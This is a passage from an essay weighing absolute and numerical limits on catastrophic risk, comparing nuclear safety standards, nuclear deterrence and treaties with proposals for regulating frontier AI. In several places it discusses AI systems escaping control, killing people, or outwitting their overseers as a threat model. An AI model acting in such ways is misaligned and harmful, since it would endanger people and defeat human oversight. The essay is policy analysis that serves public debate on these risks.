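| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers in any industry should ordinarily bear | 9.5% | 8.3 million |
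| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large plant | 1% | 830,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | 0.1% | 83,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | 0.01% | 8,300 |

The figures for a century come from this formula:

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

A yearly chance of one in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) and about 9.5% over a thousand years. A limit that seems strict for one neighbour of a chemical plant would therefore be very loose for humanity, although each person's yearly chance of dying is the same in both cases. If the plant's neighbours face separate risks, a few of them may die, whereas with extinction either everyone dies or nobody does.

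The Health and Safety Executive recognised this problem for ordinary disasters and treated large accidents separately. In the 1988 edition of its report, it suggested that a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable if it caused one considerable accident in 10,000 years. To compare reactors with the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, it considered an accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or later. In the 1992 edition, it preferred to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant, because nobody could say what future reactors would be like or how many there would be.

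These figures show how far such a limit might have to fall, though nobody intended them for extinction. Suppose we tolerate an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 10,000 years, and lower the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident with 8.3 billion deaths would then be tolerable once in 83 billion years. No developer could demonstrate so low a risk, because the chance of an error in the calculation would be far greater. Applying the British approach in this way would therefore forbid any technology with a credible route to extinction. To permit such a technology, we would have to tolerate more expected deaths from it than from a reactor.

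### Limits in proposals for AI

*Affirmative safety* proposes a similar system for AI. A regulator would set a maximum probability for each kind of harm, and the developer would have to show that the risk was below it. The example limits are one in 100,000 each for AI-enabled biological weapons and loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. American regulators already require reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of serious core damage is less than once in 10,000 years.

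The example limits for AI do not specify a period or whether the risks of several developers count together. If ten companies each release five models a year for 20 years, and each of the 1,000 models just meets a limit of one in 100,000, the total risk is about 1%. AI developers also have no record of how often models escape control and kill people, whereas reactor designers can draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail.

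Perhaps for that reason, AI companies have mostly set limits on what a model can do instead of on probabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, offered advice on how to do this in February 2025. It recommends that developers stop well before the point of severe harm, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. It suggests a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model.

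The Berkeley paper also asks developers to decide whether to judge a model by the best estimate of its effect or by the upper end of the plausible range. If a company had set its limit at a doubling of success on a typical task, the models in the biology trial with novices would have passed on the best estimate (1.4 times) and failed on the upper end (2.62 times).

It also warns that small increases in danger can compound when each new model is compared only with existing ones. If each release is 10% more dangerous than the one before, the danger is 2.6 times as great after ten releases. Yet at each release, a company could argue that its new model adds little to the danger from models people can already use.

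The European Union adopted part of this approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under a December 2024 draft, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, companies were to state the conditions under which development "will not proceed". Under the final version, published in July 2025, a company that signs must set its own limit on acceptable risk, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges its model's risks acceptable.

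Companies can also change their limits. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for this, since a pause by one careful company may do little good if a careless one takes the lead. But it makes the risk Anthropic will run depend partly on how fast its rivals are moving, which has no bearing on how dangerous its own model is. The recent delay to its next model suggests that Anthropic is still willing to wait, but the old pledge committed it to pause even if it became unwilling.

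Saunders thinks fixed rules are valuable because people in a race misjudge both the danger and their own motives. He recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated Critical. A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he could not imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such a model until the company had reduced the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. He remained uneasy because the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers.

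Yet even Saunders does not hold to an absolute limit. He would prefer proof that a system's risk is acceptably low, whatever its benefits, but he expects that nobody will be able to provide it. He therefore weighs risks against benefits instead, and suggests that benefits perhaps ten times the harms might be enough. In the medical example, a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction means 8.3 million expected deaths against 100 million lives saved. Saunders thinks such a chance is probably too high, but it would pass a tenfold test that counted only people now alive. To rule it out, he would have to count future generations or keep a separate limit on the probability of extinction.

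### Nine states keep nuclear weapons

The second premise is only that nuclear weapons can threaten such losses, and there is good evidence that they can threaten the loss of communities and small peoples. But nine states keep nuclear weapons, and many others rely on an ally's. If no benefit can justify the risk, all of them are acting wrongly. Anyone who cannot believe that has a reason to doubt the first premise.

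The fact that people tolerate a risk is weak evidence that they should. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones" (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, New York Times, September 2026). Nuclear weapons have existed for more than 80 years, so most people have never lived without them. We need to know whether the governments that keep them have a good argument for doing so.

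Their main argument is deterrence. A government will not attack, on this view, if:

gain from the attack < chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation

Nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that the expected loss from attacking a nuclear state is enormous, even if the chance of retaliation is modest. Some states keep missiles on submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy all their weapons in a surprise attack. Since 1945 no two nuclear states have fought an all-out war, although India and Pakistan have fought limited ones. Supporters of deterrence credit the weapons for this. Others credit trade, alliances or the memory of the Second World War, and 80 years is too short to separate these causes.

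The benefit of deterrence could still be very large. The Second World War killed about 70 million people, so deterrence would save about that many lives a century if it prevented one such war in that time. The nuclear specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave an 8% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which means at least 64 million expected deaths. The lives saved and the expected deaths are about equal on these figures, so either side can get the result it wants by assuming that deterrence prevents two such wars or none.

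A government may keep nuclear weapons to deter another state that could destroy its people, and that danger would remain if it disarmed alone. When every option carries a risk that the rule forbids, the government cannot use the rule to choose between them. The International Court of Justice faced nearly the same problem in 1996, when it could not say whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons if its own survival is at stake. The first premise is therefore convincing only where a safer option exists.

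Supporters of a ban answer that governments can create a safer option by disarming together. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It has been in force since January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. The treaty bars them from making, testing, owning, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats and the Red Cross movement had made the case for a ban at conferences on what the weapons do to people. They argued that no country could treat the casualties of even one explosion over a city, that accidents could start a war, and that the effects would cross borders.

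The last argument is about consent. People in countries far from a nuclear war could starve because of its soot, yet they may get little or nothing from deterrence and never agreed to bear its risks. This is a much better objection to deterrence than one based on the expected number of deaths, because it holds even if deterrence prevents more deaths than it causes.

None of the nine nuclear states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with biological and chemical weapons, so that governments eventually find them harder to keep. Critics reply that such pressure works mainly in democracies and might lead them to disarm before other states do.

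The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a compromise. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire the weapons and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

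India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Countries such as Japan and Germany may have stayed out of the race mainly because the United States promised to defend them. The number of warheads has fallen since the 1980s mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did reduce the danger, but it did so by limiting a risk that an absolute rule would forbid.

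Whether the remaining risk would meet a numerical limit depends on whose estimate we use. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about one in 14,000 a year, and its experienced forecasters put it at about one in 110,000, if we spread their estimates evenly over the years to 2100. Under a limit of one in 100,000 a year, today's arsenals would be unacceptable by the specialists' estimate and only just acceptable by the forecasters'.

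### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons became prominent on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gave no probability of extinction and did not call for a ban, so people could sign it and keep building AI systems, as many did.

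The Future of Life Institute went further in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), which called for an agreement on AI modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international agency to monitor it, and a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make such an agreement harder to write and enforce.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is general-purpose. A warhead is for destruction, and inspectors can measure how close a country is to having one. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a typical bomb needs about 90%. There is no similar way to measure whether an AI model is helpful or dangerous, because the same model can help both a doctor and a poisoner. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are one model with different filters. Regulators sometimes use the amount of computation used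 to train a model as a rough guide to its danger, but a small model can be dangerous in one field, and a large model can be harmless in most.

AI also spreads as software. Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that a government seeking a nuclear bomb has to obtain scarce material and build large plants, whereas a model spreads cheaply once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts models will find nothing missing. Makrehchi thinks traditional treaties may be too slow to deal with this. His point applies mainly to models that already exist. Training a leading model still takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a copied file.

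AI also has far larger civilian benefits than nuclear weapons. If every nuclear weapon vanished, hospitals and farms would carry on, and the main loss would be whatever deterrence provides. A ban on a powerful AI system might lead to deaths by preventing the discovery of new medicines. This difference matters most to people who weigh benefits against risks. Defenders of an absolute limit hold that no benefit is enough, but they will find it harder to persuade voters whose illnesses AI might help treat.

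Finally, AI has no single destructive act like the launch of a missile, which a president orders knowing roughly what it will do. An AI catastrophe might follow from thousands of ordinary decisions to give systems more access and less supervision, as in Kasirzadeh's imagined world of 2040. It would then be unclear when a ban on "use" applied, and lawmakers would have to forbid some earlier step that may look harmless.

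Howard adds that we know exactly how nuclear weapons could destroy us, whereas there is no scientific basis for predicting extinction from AI. He overstates the contrast by calling it "rock-solid science" that a nuclear winter would kill nearly all higher plants and animals, which goes well beyond what the disputed models of soot and famine predict. But he is right that the route to extinction is less clear for AI, and many researchers agree. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that he would worry far more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI.

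In one respect, the risk from AI is harder to justify than the risk from nuclear weapons. The main argument for keeping nuclear weapons is that they deter enemies from attacking. The threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident, and it may not deter a terrorist who cannot be found. A government that builds an AI system it cannot control does not protect its people from a rival's system, because its own might kill them. If deterrence is the only good reason to accept the nuclear risk, the builders of dangerous AI need a different justification.

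### A narrower ban

People who accept the argument can reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons only has to show that some losses are too great to risk for a technology's benefits. The size of the loss does not depend on whether a warhead or a computer program causes it. They can also argue for acting early because models are easy to copy, and it is too late to control a model once thousands of people have it.

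Those who argue that such risks may not be run can best answer the objection about lost benefits by proposing a much narrower ban. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues against building general-purpose AI that exceeds human abilities, but would allow weaker or more specialised systems under proportionate oversight. It proposes enforcing this by tracking the computing power that developers use. Much of the medical benefit might survive such a ban. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs, and it cannot plan or negotiate.

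The weak point of the argument is the claim that superhuman general AI would be "inherently uncontrollable". If that is true, the case for a ban is very strong, because no safety work could bring the risk below any sensible limit. But *Keep the Future Human* supports the claim mainly by asking how we could control something that we can neither understand nor predict. People do control some things they understand poorly. For example, farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But farm animals don't try to outwit farmers, so the example is only slightly reassuring. Neither side can prove its case, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* and the Future of Life Institute both put it on the developer, as regulators do with reactors and new medicines. This seems right where the possible victims have not agreed to the risk and could not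 recover from a mistake.

The forecasts from 2022 also suggest a risk well above the limit of one in 100,000 a year. Spread evenly to 2100, the AI specialists' estimate of extinction from AI comes to about one in 2,600 a year, and the experienced forecasters' to about one in 20,000. Even the more sceptical group would therefore have to object to the risk under that limit. The real risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, since it depends on systems that nobody has built yet, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would not trust either number.

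Even a narrow ban does good only if it lowers the total risk, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Saunders accepts that this can sometimes justify continuing, but only if those racing find out how close the rival is, seriously try to negotiate, and decide beforehand when to stop. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Hitler. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany was not going to have a bomb and left Los Alamos. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed and finished the weapon.
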